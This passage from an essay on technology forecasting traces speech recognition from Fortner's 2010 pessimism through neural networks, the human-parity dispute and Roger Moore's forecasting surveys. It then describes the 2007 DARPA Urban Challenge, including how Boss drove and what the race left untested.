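Fortner's most basic argument was that sound does not carry enough information to identify the words. A computer also needs grammar and meaning, he argued, and attempts to supply them had failed. Programs that analysed sentence structure were about 80 percent right on unrestricted text. In 2005 Microsoft had given up on MindNet, a project to work out the meanings of words from dictionaries and encyclopedias. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that machines might become intelligent by learning to understand speech, but Fortner wrote that they would have to be intelligent before they could understand it. He was right that recognisers needed more context,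 but he wrongly assumed that they could not get it from statistics.

Finally, he said the research funders had given up. Roberto Pieraccini, the chief technology officer of a speech company, answered this in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, he wrote, DARPA moved its money to a large project that interpreted speech and text in many languages, mostly for security. The field had lost some of its funding for conversation with machines, but thousands of researchers were still at work.

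Jeff Foley of Nuance, which by then owned Dragon, replied that nobody can discuss accuracy without saying what the task is. His reply is quoted by kmaclean (2010) in *Rest in Peas*, a forum post named after the essay. Foley said Dragon's program did much better than 80 percent when transcribing one person who had trained it and spoke into a close microphone. He conceded that transcribing a conversation among several people who ignore the computer was a different task, and that other technologies were "still tackling" it.

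Independent evidence supports Foley on dictation, though he had a product to defend. Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* repeats Fortner's 80 percent figure and largely agrees with Fortner, but it also describes a man who read a poem to his computer in 2004 and again in 2008. In 2004, his computer transcribed "Like a baby, it listens" as "like a baby, it nuisance". In 2008, after five minutes of voice training, the software got all but two words right.

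Readers immediately used the essay as evidence about AI in general. EconLog cited it against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected growing computing power to lead to human-level machines. Pieraccini was more hopeful and wrote that "some smart kid from a university somewhere" would find a better method, though he did not say when.

### What neural networks changed

A neural network is a program with layers of adjustable numbers, which engineers tune on examples until it gives the right answers. At first, the new systems kept the hidden Markov model and used a neural network only to estimate how well the sound fit each of the model's states. The network could take in many neighbouring slices of sound at once, and it learned from the recordings which combinations of features mattered.

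Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, reported that deep neural networks cut the error rate on a set of telephone calls from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. Prasad and colleagues had already reached 17.9 percent on those calls with the old method, by processing each call more than once and adjusting to the speaker. The 27.4 percent came from a simpler version that did neither. But a single change had removed about a third of the errors, a larger share than the whole effort of 2004.

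Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) report in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* that the best error rate on Switchboard dropped from 14 percent to 8.0, 6.6 and 5.8 percent within a few years, and that their own system at IBM then reached 5.5 percent. By then researchers were also using networks as language models, which could carry information forward from any earlier word, so "letters" could affect the choice of "were". These networks could also apply what they had learned about one word to similar words.

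IBM's results on the 2003 test show how much of the gain came from the method. In 2004 its system had 2,100 hours of training speech and an error rate of 16.1 percent. In 2017 a single network trained on about 1,975 hours reached 10.2 percent, even with an older kind of language model. Researchers had not used that test for over a decade, so they had not been tuning their systems to it. Computing power now helped too. Training one such network took about two weeks on a graphics processor, a chip that does many calculations at once.

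Moore's lines had implied that a system trained on 10,000 hours of speech would still get 10 to 20 percent of words wrong. IBM's full system was trained on a fifth as much and got 5.5 percent wrong on Switchboard and 10.3 percent on CallHome, although telephone calls are harder than the news broadcasts Moore had studied. Developers eventually collected data on the scale he described. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours, but these covered many languages and recording conditions, and Whisper still made mistakes.

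The flat curve showed the limit of one method but not when a better one would arrive, so extending it was as unsafe as extending the earlier improvement. Fortner put the error rate at 90 percent in 1993 and just under 50 percent in 1995. A straight line through those points reaches zero in 1997, and a constant percentage decline gives about 9 percent in 2001, when the actual rate was at least 20 percent. Someone who then assumed that the rate would stay at 20 percent would have predicted almost four times the actual rate for 2017.

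Moore's forecast held up better because it was conditional. He predicted what would happen if the method stayed the same, and said that the method should change.

There were also early signs of the change, but they were easy to miss. One part of Prasad and colleagues' 2004 system already used a neural network as a language model, which lowered the error rate by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues mentioned "increasingly successful" neural methods when comparing their work with other techniques. A forecaster who read both papers at the time would have found one small gain among many, with no obvious reason to expect it to matter more than the others.

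### The dispute over human parity

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system made errors on 5.9 percent of the words in the Switchboard test, the same rate as professional transcribers. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) explains how Microsoft measured the human rate. The company already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week it added the test calls without comment. One person typed each transcript and another corrected it. In a February 2017 revision of the paper, Microsoft's system was slightly ahead of the transcribers on both halves of the test.

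IBM's team was suspicious, because researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4 percent. But Xiong and colleagues traced that figure to a "personal communication" whose source nobody could find, so IBM commissioned its own measurement. Three transcribers, selected for the quality of their past work, listened to each recording three or four times, and a fourth checked their transcripts.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
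|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Both human measurements can be right, because people make fewer mistakes when they take more care. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work on similar calls, in which very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1 to 4.5 percent of words and quick ones on 9.6 percent. Microsoft had matched professionals doing their ordinary work, while IBM compared its system with the best of three people who were trying hard.

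On Switchboard this hardly matters, since IBM's system made only four more errors per thousand words than the best transcriber. On CallHome it made 50% more errors than the best transcriber, and Saon and colleagues called parity there "a distant dream". They also found that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the training recordings, some in as many as eight other conversations. The networks were very good at memorising how people speak, so this overlap gave them an advantage. Microsoft's claim was therefore true of one test and one standard of human performance, but did not show that computers could follow conversation in general as well as people.

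### From parity to the tests of 2026

The year Fortner wrote his obituary for speech recognition, the journalist Matt Thompson predicted that automatic transcription would soon become "fast, free, and decent". In 2012, the reporter Wade Roush found in Xconomy's *Waiting for the Speakularity* that phones could take down a text message or a short e-mail, but had great trouble with several people talking over one another. In 2020, four years after the announcement of parity, he wrote in Scientific American's *When Will Speech-Recognition Software Finally Be Good Enough?* that online services had become fast and cheap, but he was still waiting for "decent" transcription. Correcting a transcript with 94 percent accuracy could take almost as long as typing it, and the services claimed at most 95 percent, only for clear, unaccented speech.

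Meanwhile many people had begun using speech recognition for more than dictating letters. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* had objected in 2010 that Fortner overlooked mobile phones, where people mostly need a few words at a time. By 2017 tens of millions of people used Nuance's speech systems every day, according to Speech Technology's *The 2017 Speech Industry Star Performers*. That figure covers all of Nuance's speech products, so it does not measure how many people had given up typing. Dragon had also adopted neural networks, which Nuance claimed made it at least 24 percent more accurate.

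*The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021) said that computers had beaten professional transcribers on the two most popular tests, but that people still understood speech better in most settings. It predicted that by 2030 software would do 99 percent of the work of transcription services, leaving people to check quality and handle the difficult passages.

Researchers have since moved to harder tests. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) describes a public ranking that by March 2026 compared 86 systems on twelve sets of recordings. Its creators wanted to go beyond the short English clips that dominated earlier tests and, as *Position* (2026) notes, to report each system's speed as well as its accuracy. They note that no system is best at everything.

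Error rates still depend heavily on the recording. For Canary-Qwen, a model released in July 2025, NVIDIA reported error rates of 1.6 percent on clearly read audiobooks and about 10 percent on both meetings and company earnings calls whose speakers have many different accents. Those rates amount to about 5 mistakes per 300 words for the audiobooks and about 30 for the meetings and calls.

Long recordings of several people are even harder to transcribe, because a useful transcript must also show who is speaking. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (October 2026) introduced a test of 297 long videos in six languages. The nine models it evaluated had to identify who spoke, when each person started and stopped, and what they said, which is what Roush had wanted for his interviews in 2012.

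## What speech researchers predicted in five surveys

Most old forecasts survive because someone remembered them, and people tend to remember the ones that turned out strikingly right or wrong. Speech researchers' forecasts have been recorded more systematically. Every six years from 1997 to 2021, Roger Moore, who had estimated how many hours of speech a recogniser would need, asked people at a leading workshop when a fixed list of events would happen. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) gives the results of all five surveys.

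The engineers' association IEEE runs the workshop, called Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding. In 1997 the organisers expected about 160 people and gave priority to authors presenting papers, according to IEEE's *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding Workshop* (1997). The respondents were therefore mostly speech researchers, not people who sold or bought dictation programs.

Each person received twelve statements, such as "More than 50% of new PCs have dictation on them", and wrote down the year each would become true, or an X for "never". They could give a year in the past. Later surveys repeated the twelve statements and added others, bringing the total to thirty by 2015. The figures below cover only the original twelve.

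| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years ahead | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% |

The median is the middle answer, with "never" counted as later than any year. It is a much safer summary than the mean here, because a few people wrote down years like 3001 or 10,000. Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, used means, and reported that automatic captions on television had come much closer, since the mean date had moved from 2031 to 2018. But only about 75 people had given a date for captions in 1997, and one of them had written 3001. Without that answer, the 1997 mean is also about 2018. The median moved slightly later, from 2010 to 2012. (Moore and Marxer's table misprints the 1997 horizon for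 captions as 3 years. From 1997 to 2010 is 13.)

### The results of 1997 stay out of print

Moore presented the first results at the workshop. They were "surprisingly negative", and after a lively discussion of how funding agencies might react, those present agreed not to publish them in the open literature. The results were published only in 2005, together with those of the 2003 survey, although the workshop's web page carried a link to "the results of this year's survey".

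Still, the decision affected what outsiders could easily read. In 1998 Dragon's management was telling everyone that computers without speech recognition would soon seem primitive, while the researchers did not publish their doubts in journals. The published forecasts from those years therefore make the field seem more confident than it was.

### How fast the dates moved

The slippage rate is the number of years by which a forecast date moves later for each year that passes:

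slippage rate = (new date − old date) / years between the two forecasts

Between the 1997 and 2003 surveys, the overall median moved from 2010 to 2020, a rate of 10/6, or about 1.7 years per year. The rate was about 1.3 from 2003 to 2009, −0.5 from 2009 to 2015 and 0.8 from 2015 to 2021.

At a rate of 0, the predicted date stays the same, and the event gets a year closer every year. At a rate of 1, the event stays equally far away. Forecasts of when voice control would be as common in cars as power windows came close to this. The median was ten years away in 1997, and nine to eleven years away in every survey since. Above 1, the event gets further away. This happened in the first two intervals, when the overall median horizon grew from 13 years to 17 and then 19. A negative rate means that the predicted date moved earlier.

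Rates between 0 and 1 are easy to misread, because the date keeps slipping although the event is getting closer. If the rate r stays the same, a horizon of H years shrinks by 1 − r each year and reaches zero after

H / (1 − r) years

With the 9-year horizon from 2021 and the latest rate of 5/6, that gives 54 years. The result shows how much slippage can delay an event that is supposedly nine years away. It is not a forecast for 2075, because the overall median mixes twelve different events, some of which the respondents thought had already happened.

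One respondent in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years", adding that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would remain valid for the next 25. The joke about slipping forecasts has held up well, since the median horizon was ten years in the 2015 survey and nine in the 2021 survey.

The individual rates are rough because respondents favor round years such as 2030 and 2050, so a slight change in opinion can move a median from one round year to the next. A five-year jump changes the rate over a six-year interval by 0.8. The rate also depends on how the answers are summarized. Between 1997 and 2003 the medians give a rate of 1.7, but Moore and Marxer also describe the answers as having shifted six years on average, which is a rate of 1. By either measure, respondents in 2003 expected the events to be no closer than respondents in 1997 had. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects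 for speech technology*, reached the same conclusion about the whole period from 1997 to 2009.

### Products came later than the researchers expected

The overall median hides two opposite movements, which appear when the statements are taken separately.

| Statement (shortened) | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
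| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Booking flights by talking to a machine is the norm | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Machines transcribe courts and parliaments | 2020 | 2020 | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Recognition is as accurate as an average transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| A machine passes for human in a ten-minute phone call | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
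| Most recognisers have dropped hidden Markov models | – | 2040 | 2033 | 2025 | 2025 |

In later surveys, respondents mostly gave later dates for the statements about products in use. In 1997 the median respondent expected voice recognition to be commonly available at home by 2007. In 2021 the median was 2022, and Moore and Marxer treat the statement as having come true. If that is right, the first forecast was about fifteen years too early, even though the workshop had thought the results too gloomy for funders.

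The evidence for 2022 is the respondents' opinion, not a count of households, and "commonly available" is vague. But a new product contributed to the change of mood. Amazon unveiled the Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, in November 2014, according to the timeline in Moore's *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, and several respondents in 2015 cited the Echo as a sign of progress.

The answers about dictation on PCs show how respondents read such statements. At the 1997 meeting, many firmly believed that most PCs would come with dictation, but they were unsure how many people would use it. Dragon's management published a less careful view the next year. By 2003 Microsoft had built speech recognition into its office software, yet the median prediction had moved from 2000 to 2010 and 15 percent answered "never". Perhaps some respondents were thinking of use, although the statement covered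 only what would be on the machine.

The forecast about booking flights by telephone failed for a different reason. The share of respondents who answered "never" rose from 5 percent in 1997 to 41 percent in 2015. Moore and Marxer report in the 2016 version of *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* that respondents cited booking on the web as easier. The forecast depended on what would compete with the telephone as well as on speech recognition, so it would have been wrong even if speech recognition had improved as fast as the respondents of 1997 hoped.

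Telephone menus had no such rival within the same call. In 1997 respondents expected companies to adopt spoken menus to save money, and pointed out that callers might get no choice. Hardly anyone in any of the surveys answered "never". But the median predicted date still slipped from 2002 to 2008, 2015, 2018 and 2021, so a strong business reason did not make the forecasts reliable.

The expected date of widespread use can also get later while the technology improves. In 2015 the median forecast for when most mobile phone searches would be spoken was 2025. In 2021, after six years of better recognisers and millions of voice assistants, it was 2042, a slippage rate of 2.8. The 2021 figure comes from very few people, but other evidence points the same way. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore, Li and Liao, 2016) found that ordinary people asked about similar statements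 were more optimistic than the experts, but most still preferred typing to talking, citing accuracy, privacy and the need to be online. *Is spoken language all-or-nothing?* (Moore, 2016) called the use of voice assistants "frustratingly low" and attributed it to a gap between what people expect of a talking machine and what it can do.

### Methods changed sooner

In 2003 the organisers added a statement about the researchers' own work: most speech recognisers would completely abandon hidden Markov models, the statistical method behind Dragon's programs. The median answer was 2040, and 41 percent said it would never happen. A companion statement about n-grams, the language models that rely on how often short runs of words occur, had a median of 2100, with 47 percent answering "never".

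Both dates look much too late. The median for hidden Markov models moved earlier, to 2033 and then to 2025, as neural networks took over. OpenAI's Whisper of 2022 and NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen of 2025 use neural networks to turn sound into text, with no hidden Markov model. These are only two systems, and "completely abandon" is a strict phrase, so people could still argue about the exact year. But for 2040 to be right, at least half of all recognisers would have to keep using hidden Markov models for more than another decade.

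The medians make the 2003 respondents look more uniformly wrong than they were. When 47 percent answer "never", the median is one of the latest years anyone gave. Among those who gave a year, the mean was 2022 for n-grams and 2029 for hidden Markov models, even though some wrote 2200. So more than half the respondents expected the standard methods to be replaced, and on average they had the timing about right.

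These statements were also unusual because the respondents themselves would decide the outcome. Bernsen (2002), introducing a similar timeline of speech technology for a European workshop, pointed out that even a projection that comes true depends on people acting to make it true. Researchers could switch methods without any customer having to buy anything. Once neural networks gave better results on the standard tests, researchers had a strong reason to switch and faced few of the obstacles that had delayed products.

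Forecasts of human-like ability also moved earlier, though it is harder to say when these abilities arrived. In 1997 the median date for a machine that could talk on the phone for ten minutes without being recognised as one was 2050, and 30 percent said "never". By 2021 the median was 2030 and nobody said "never". In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephones businesses to make bookings, and people objected that it might deceive whoever picked up. A booking is a short call on a narrow subject, so Duplex did not meet the statement. But the statement requires only that such a call be possible, not that it be common. For 2050 to be right, the step from a convincing booking to ten minutes of convincing chat would have to take about thirty years, which now seems very unlikely.

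The forecast for matching an average human transcriber is harder to judge. In 2015 the median prediction was 2030. In 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional transcribers on the Switchboard telephone calls, which would make the forecast fourteen years too late. Yet in 2021 the median was still 2030. The respondents knew about Microsoft's result but evidently did not think it settled the matter, probably because they had a wider range of recordings in mind, so by their standard the forecast is still open.

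Part of the reason experts appear too early about products and too late about methods is that we are judging their forecasts in 2026. A forecast of 2007 can already have proved too early, while a forecast of 2050 can only be too late or unsettled. Since the respondents gave products near dates and new methods distant ones, some of the contrast would appear even if their errors were random.

One forecast about methods was a counterexample, because it slipped as forecasts about products did. In 2015 the organisers added a statement that deep neural networks would replace all the major components of a speech system. The median predicted year was 2022 in that survey and 2025 in the 2021 survey. By 2015 everyone at the workshop had seen neural networks work, whereas the very late dates came from people who were asked about a replacement before there was a convincing one.

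### How much the answers of 21 people can show

In 1997 and 2003, just under half of those attending filled in the form. In 2015 only 61 people replied, although the workshop had record attendance, and in 2021 only 21 did. Nobody knows how those who didn't reply would have answered.

Even a random sample of 21 would leave a lot of room for error. The field's true median would have about a 97 percent chance of lying between the sixth-earliest answer and the sixth-latest. Where nobody in the sample answered "never", one in eight people in the field could still hold that view, since a random sample of 21 would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

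Moore and Marxer see a "dramatic increase in optimism" in the 2021 results, partly because the share of "never" answers fell from 17 to 2 percent. They infer that respondents answered carefully, since 62 percent were willing to put their names to their answers, up from 11 percent in 2015. But people who sign their forecasts may be more confident than the rest.

One of the original statements, useful as a check, predicts that hoarseness from talking all day will become a leading cause of time off work and that people will buy keyboards as an alternative to speaking. In 2015, 76 percent of respondents said this would never happen. In 2021 only 10 percent (two people) said so, and the median predicted date was 2070. Nothing happened in those six years to make the prediction much more likely to come true, so the 2021 respondents must have been a different sort of group or have treated the question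 differently, perhaps as a joke.

The statement about hoarseness and another, that there will be no more need for speech research, account for about three-fifths of the fall in "never" answers between 2015 and 2021. Some of the optimism was probably real, since fewer people answered "never" to nearly all the serious statements too, and the change had begun in 2015, when there were three times as many respondents. But the size of the 2021 jump in optimism deserves little weight.

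The 2009 survey, the largest of the five, also asked how long each person had worked in the field. Experience had no correlation with optimism or pessimism, so counting only the most senior respondents would not have made the predicted dates earlier or later. This result does not show whether the more experienced respondents were more accurate.

### Kurzweil's dates and the researchers'

Six of the statements added in 2003 came from books by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, so the surveys let readers compare his predicted dates with those of speech researchers.

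| Statement (shortened) | Kurzweil | Researchers in 2003 | Researchers in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People create most text by speech recognition | 2009 | 2100 | 2050 |
| Answering machines converse with callers | 2000s | 2015 | 2030 |
| Most routine business involves a simulated person | 2009 | 2043 | 2070 |
| Telephones translate between languages | 2000s | 2030 | 2034 |
| Most computing is by gesture and conversation | 2019 | 2053 | 2050 |
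| Pocket listening machines for the hearing impaired are common | 2019 | 2020 | 2026 |

The researchers' dates for all six were later, usually by decades. Kurzweil reasoned from the price and speed of computers, which had improved exponentially for about a century, and expected information technology in general to do the same. Like Dragon's management in 1998, he had no comparable trend for people's habits.

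In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded his prediction about dictation "partially correct". His main evidence was that a free dictation app had become popular on the iPhone in December 2009, and he conceded that dictation did not yet produce the majority of text. He had predicted only that it would, so the prediction was wrong. He gave the same grade to his prediction that conversational programs, often with animated faces, would be ubiquitous in simple business transactions, though he admitted that they were not ubiquitous and probably would not be for several years. The researchers' doubts about both predictions were much better founded.

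The outcome for translating telephones is less clear-cut. Kurzweil had earlier predicted that they would be demonstrated in the late 1990s and available in the following decade. He later predicted that people would commonly use them by 2009. When he graded that forecast, he wrote that none had been on sale in June 2009, but that by December such apps were among the most popular on several kinds of phone. One of them, Jibbigo, translated between spoken Spanish and English.

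That same year, the workshop's respondents predicted translating telephones for 2040. Microsoft launched Skype Translator, which translates calls, in December 2014, and in the 2015 survey nobody answered "never" any more. But the median was still 2035, and in 2021 it was 2034. The survey statement describes telephones that "allow two people across the globe to speak to each other", but doesn't specify the languages or how many mistakes are acceptable. If it means that people can buy a phone app that translates speech between some pair of languages, Kurzweil was right almost to the year and the researchers' predictions were decades too late. If it means that any two people can rely on such a phone for an ordinary conversation, Kurzweil's prediction was too early and the researchers' date has yet to arrive.

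## The DARPA Urban Challenge and what a demonstration shows

Speech researchers could measure progress by running new systems on old recordings, but people who wanted to know how close driverless cars were had to rely mostly on demonstrations. The most impressive early demonstration was DARPA's Urban Challenge on November 3, 2007, a race for driverless cars through mock city traffic. Six of the eleven finalists completed it, and some people concluded that such cars would soon be on ordinary roads.

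### From a model of 1960 to the Mojave Desert

General Motors gave the first famous demonstration of driverless cars at the 1939 World's Fair in New York, without a working car. It showed visitors a huge model of America in 1960, with cars travelling under automatic control on motorways, but no such motorways existed in 1960.

In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his team got a van to drive itself along an empty stretch of motorway at about 60 miles an hour, using cameras to find the lane. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98 percent of the way, while they worked the pedals. Congress had already set a 1997 target for an automated road or test track. Engineers met it with a demonstration near San Diego, but no automated motorway for the public followed.

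DARPA's desert races were a harder kind of demonstration than those drives, because the organisers, not the researchers, chose the route. DARPA started the races partly because of Congress's goal for 2015. Its *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists what happened to each of the fifteen vehicles that qualified for the first race, over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Two withdrew before the start, and none of the others finished. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm got furthest, leaving the course on a mountain bend after 7.4 miles. Another vehicle flipped over at its first right-angle turn, and a third got stuck on a rock the size of a football.

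Nineteen months later, in October 2005, 23 vehicles attempted a 132-mile course. The teams learned the exact route two hours before they started. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford's Stanley won in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 8 seconds.

In its report to Congress, DARPA (2006) concluded that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at speeds and distances useful to the military, but that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge". DARPA's director, Tony Tether, was less careful when DARPA (2006) announced the next race, saying the vehicles had shown they could get where they were going "just as you or I would drive from one city to the next". The desert race had been designed to avoid the other traffic that people meet when driving between cities.

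### Eleven finalists in mock city traffic

The Urban Challenge put the cars among other traffic. They had to cover 60 miles in less than six hours while obeying traffic laws, merging and waiting their turn at junctions. The first prize was $2 million.

DARPA received 89 applications. It screened them using technical papers, videos and visits to the teams, and invited 35 teams (36 according to the winning team's paper) to eight days of qualifying at a former air force base in Victorville, California. One qualifying course made the cars merge into two-way traffic between concrete barriers. Another took them past parked cars and into a parking space, and a third tested four-way stops and blocked roads. Eleven teams reached the final.

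Two days before the race, DARPA gave the finalists a digital map showing the position of every road on the course and its number of lanes. Teams received each car's list of checkpoints only five minutes before it set off, so they couldn't plan its route in advance. Most of the roads were the base's old residential streets, and DARPA had added some dirt roads.

Professional drivers in thirty Ford Tauruses with safety cages provided the human traffic. Each robot was followed by a chase car whose driver could pause the robot by radio or shut off its engine. About 150 officials judged the driving by the California Driver Handbook, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007), and DARPA converted infractions into time penalties.

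By mid-morning almost half the field was out. Officials stopped a robot truck called TerraMax as it was about to drive into a building, and another robot pulled off the road into a carport. The six robots still running all finished. The winner was Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe from Carnegie Mellon and its partners, which took 4 hours, 10 minutes and 20 seconds (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008, *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*). Boss averaged 14 miles an hour. Stanford's Junior was about 19 minutes slower and Virginia Tech's Odin about 26. Only three robots finished without human intervention, and the other three needed minor help.

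DARPA's accounts of the finish differ. Its early page has Junior crossing the finish line a minute before Boss, while its later page has Boss first and Junior 19 minutes behind. The cars had started one by one, so the later page probably gives the difference in running times as if it were the gap at the finish line.

### Two collisions and five close calls

Urmson and colleagues mention one collision between robots. In *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened*, Fletcher, Teller and colleagues reviewed the webcast and the cars' data logs and found two collisions and five close calls. Both collisions involved MIT's car, Talos, and happened at walking pace.

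Talos, MIT's car, classed obstacles as moving or static. As the car moved, more of a building or parked vehicle would come into view, which could make the object seem to move. To avoid such false alarms, the software treated anything slower than 3 metres a second as static. About three hours into the race, it classed Caroline, another driverless car, as static because Caroline was creeping forward below that speed. Talos tried to drive around Caroline, and the two cars collided.

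Ninety minutes later Talos approached Cornell's Skynet, which had stopped in a junction because its software had falsely detected obstacles. A bug let Talos try to pass when it should have queued. Skynet then moved off at 1.5 metres a second, but Talos only predicted the paths of vehicles moving at 3 metres a second or more, and it turned into Skynet. Both cars were only scraped and went on to finish. Fletcher and colleagues argue that most of the causes were more than bugs. If MIT had lowered that speed threshold, for example, Talos would have braked more often for cars that were not there.

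In three of the five close calls, DARPA staff paused the cars by radio. In one of these, a robot changed lanes without allowing for another stopped in its new lane, and only the pause prevented a crash. The low number of collisions was therefore partly due to human intervention.

### How Boss drove

Boss carried satellite positioning, radars, a few cameras and several lidars, which measure distance with laser light. The main lidar scanned all around the car to a range of 70 metres, and some radars reached 200 metres. Two sensor pods above the front doors could swivel to point along side roads. The team relied mostly on lasers and radar because they measured distance and speed directly, while camera images held more information but were harder to interpret.

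Boss first had to work out where it was. At its best, satellite positioning was accurate to about 10 centimetres, but a few overhanging branches could interrupt the correction signal, and getting it back took about half an hour. Boss therefore also used downward-pointing lasers to detect the bright paint of the lane markings, then compared the markings with the map and gradually adjusted its position. At one point in the race the adjustment reached 2.5 metres, enough to put an uncorrected car in the wrong lane.

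Boss also had to track other traffic. It represented each object as either a car-sized box or a point, without trying to identify it, and estimated its position and speed. Once an object had moved for about 0.4 seconds, Boss labelled it as movable, and removed the label only after the object had stood still for about ten seconds. This helped Boss distinguish a car waiting in a queue from one parked at the roadside. It predicted that moving cars would follow their lanes, and at junctions it allowed for each way they might go.

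Planning had three levels. The top one chose the streets. It gave every stretch of road a cost, based mainly on the expected driving time, and looked for the cheapest route to the next checkpoint. If Boss found a road blocked, it added a penalty that shrank over time:

penalty = p × 2^(−a/h)

Here p is the initial penalty, a is the time since Boss last saw the blockage, and h is the time the penalty takes to halve. Boss would therefore avoid the road at first but eventually try it again, in case someone had cleared it.

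The middle level made the decisions a driver makes in traffic. At a four-way stop, a car had "arrived" when its front bumper came within 3 metres of the stop line, and cars went in order of arrival. To cross a stream of traffic that did not have to stop, Boss calculated how large a gap it needed:

time needed = time to cross + delay in the system + safety margin

Suppose crossing takes 5 seconds, the delay is half a second and the margin is 1 second, so Boss needs 6.5 seconds. A car 80 metres away at 30 miles an hour will arrive in 6 seconds, so Boss waits. If the car is 120 metres away, it will arrive in 9 seconds and Boss can go, once the gap has stayed large enough for a full second. (These numbers are invented, except for the margin and the full second of waiting.)

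The lowest level chose the exact path. Boss took a row of points a fixed distance ahead, some in the middle of the lane and some to either side, and calculated a gentle and a sharp path to each. It scored the paths for smoothness and for distance from obstacles and the middle of the lane, then followed the best one. The calculation allowed for how tightly the car could turn and how quickly the steering wheel could move, so the car could drive the path it had chosen. An electric motor on the steering column turned the wheel.

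When no path worked, Boss tried other goals 20 to 40 metres ahead, then backed up for a different view, and turned around after more failures. If it had not moved a metre in five minutes, it picked a random spot nearby and tried to drive there.

Boss needed this persistence. After swerving to avoid a car that it had wrongly detected as entering its lane, it stopped so close to a concrete wall that it could find no way out. It turned its wheels for about a minute, until its position estimate happened to shift by 2 centimetres and it calculated that it had room. Later, because of a bug, it still registered a stationary car in front of it after that car had left, so it made a U-turn and drove an extra 1.7 miles. Urmson and colleagues thought Boss might have asked for remote assistance three times if the rules had allowed it, saving about 15 minutes. In a race such delays only add time, but on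 a busy street a car that stops for a minute blocks the traffic behind it.

### What the course left out

Nuit Blanche's *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) lists DARPA's evaluation criteria, which included speed limits, stop lines, overtaking, U-turns, following distance and precedence at junctions. There seem to have been no cyclists, since DARPA's description of the traffic mentions only robots and human-driven cars.

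Urmson and colleagues list pedestrians, traffic lights, varied weather and dense traffic as complications of real cities that the cars had not faced. The map showed where the stop lines were at junctions, so Boss could look up who had to stop without reading a sign or a signal. Qualifying had included merging into dense traffic, but only on one short course. The weather was good on the day of the race. The race started at sunrise and the leaders finished before two in the afternoon, so they never drove in the dark.

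Traffic was also slow, and Boss was built for at most 30 miles an hour. The human drivers on the course were professionals who knew that the cars around them might do something strange. They could not make eye contact with a robot, so they watched its front wheels instead. The robots had even fewer cues. Before the race, Stanford's Michael Montemerlo said that a robot would not be able to interpret other cars' turn signals, according to Electronic Design's *Robotic Cars Get Street Smart*.

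These conditions make up an operating area, which is the places, roads, weather and hours in which a driverless car is designed to drive. The finalists' operating area was one mapped set of streets, in daylight and fine weather, at low speed and with no pedestrians.

### What people forecast in 2007

In February 2007, Stanford's team said it would have a car ready for urban traffic in less than a year, according to *Unmanned Cars Ready To Navigate Traffic Within A Few Years?* (Steins, 2007). Its car, Junior, came second in the race nine months later, so the forecast was right about a demonstration, but wrong if "urban traffic" meant traffic in an actual city.

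Two days after the race, MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) compared Boss to the carriage that lost its horse in the 1880s and said that the automobile "could be about to lose its driver". DARPA wrote that the finishers had proved that autonomous urban driving "could become a reality". William Whittaker, who led the winning team, told Electronic Design that once people's perception of what is possible changes, "it never goes back". Urmson and colleagues ended their paper by predicting that the future of autonomous vehicles was bright and not too distant.

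None of these four statements gives a year, so none can be scored. DARPA's is so cautious that almost nothing could refute it, and Whittaker's is about what people believe, not when they will be able to buy a car. Only the magazine clearly suggested that the change was close, and it hedged with "could".

The people who had built or tested the cars were often more careful when they discussed details. In August, DARPA's programme manager told Route Fifty's *Drive time* (2007) that the race covered "a very rich subset" of ordinary driving skills. He expected an intermediate phase before the military bought anything, and thought more commercial work might be needed first. Urmson and colleagues called the testing of such cars "an unsolved problem". *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, a later review by Campbell, How and Murray, who had taken part, also pointed to remaining long-term research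 problems.

### From six finishers to a car for sale

Anyone who concluded that driverless cars were near because six had finished the race was assuming that handling the conditions missing from the course would take little extra work. The race could not test that assumption.

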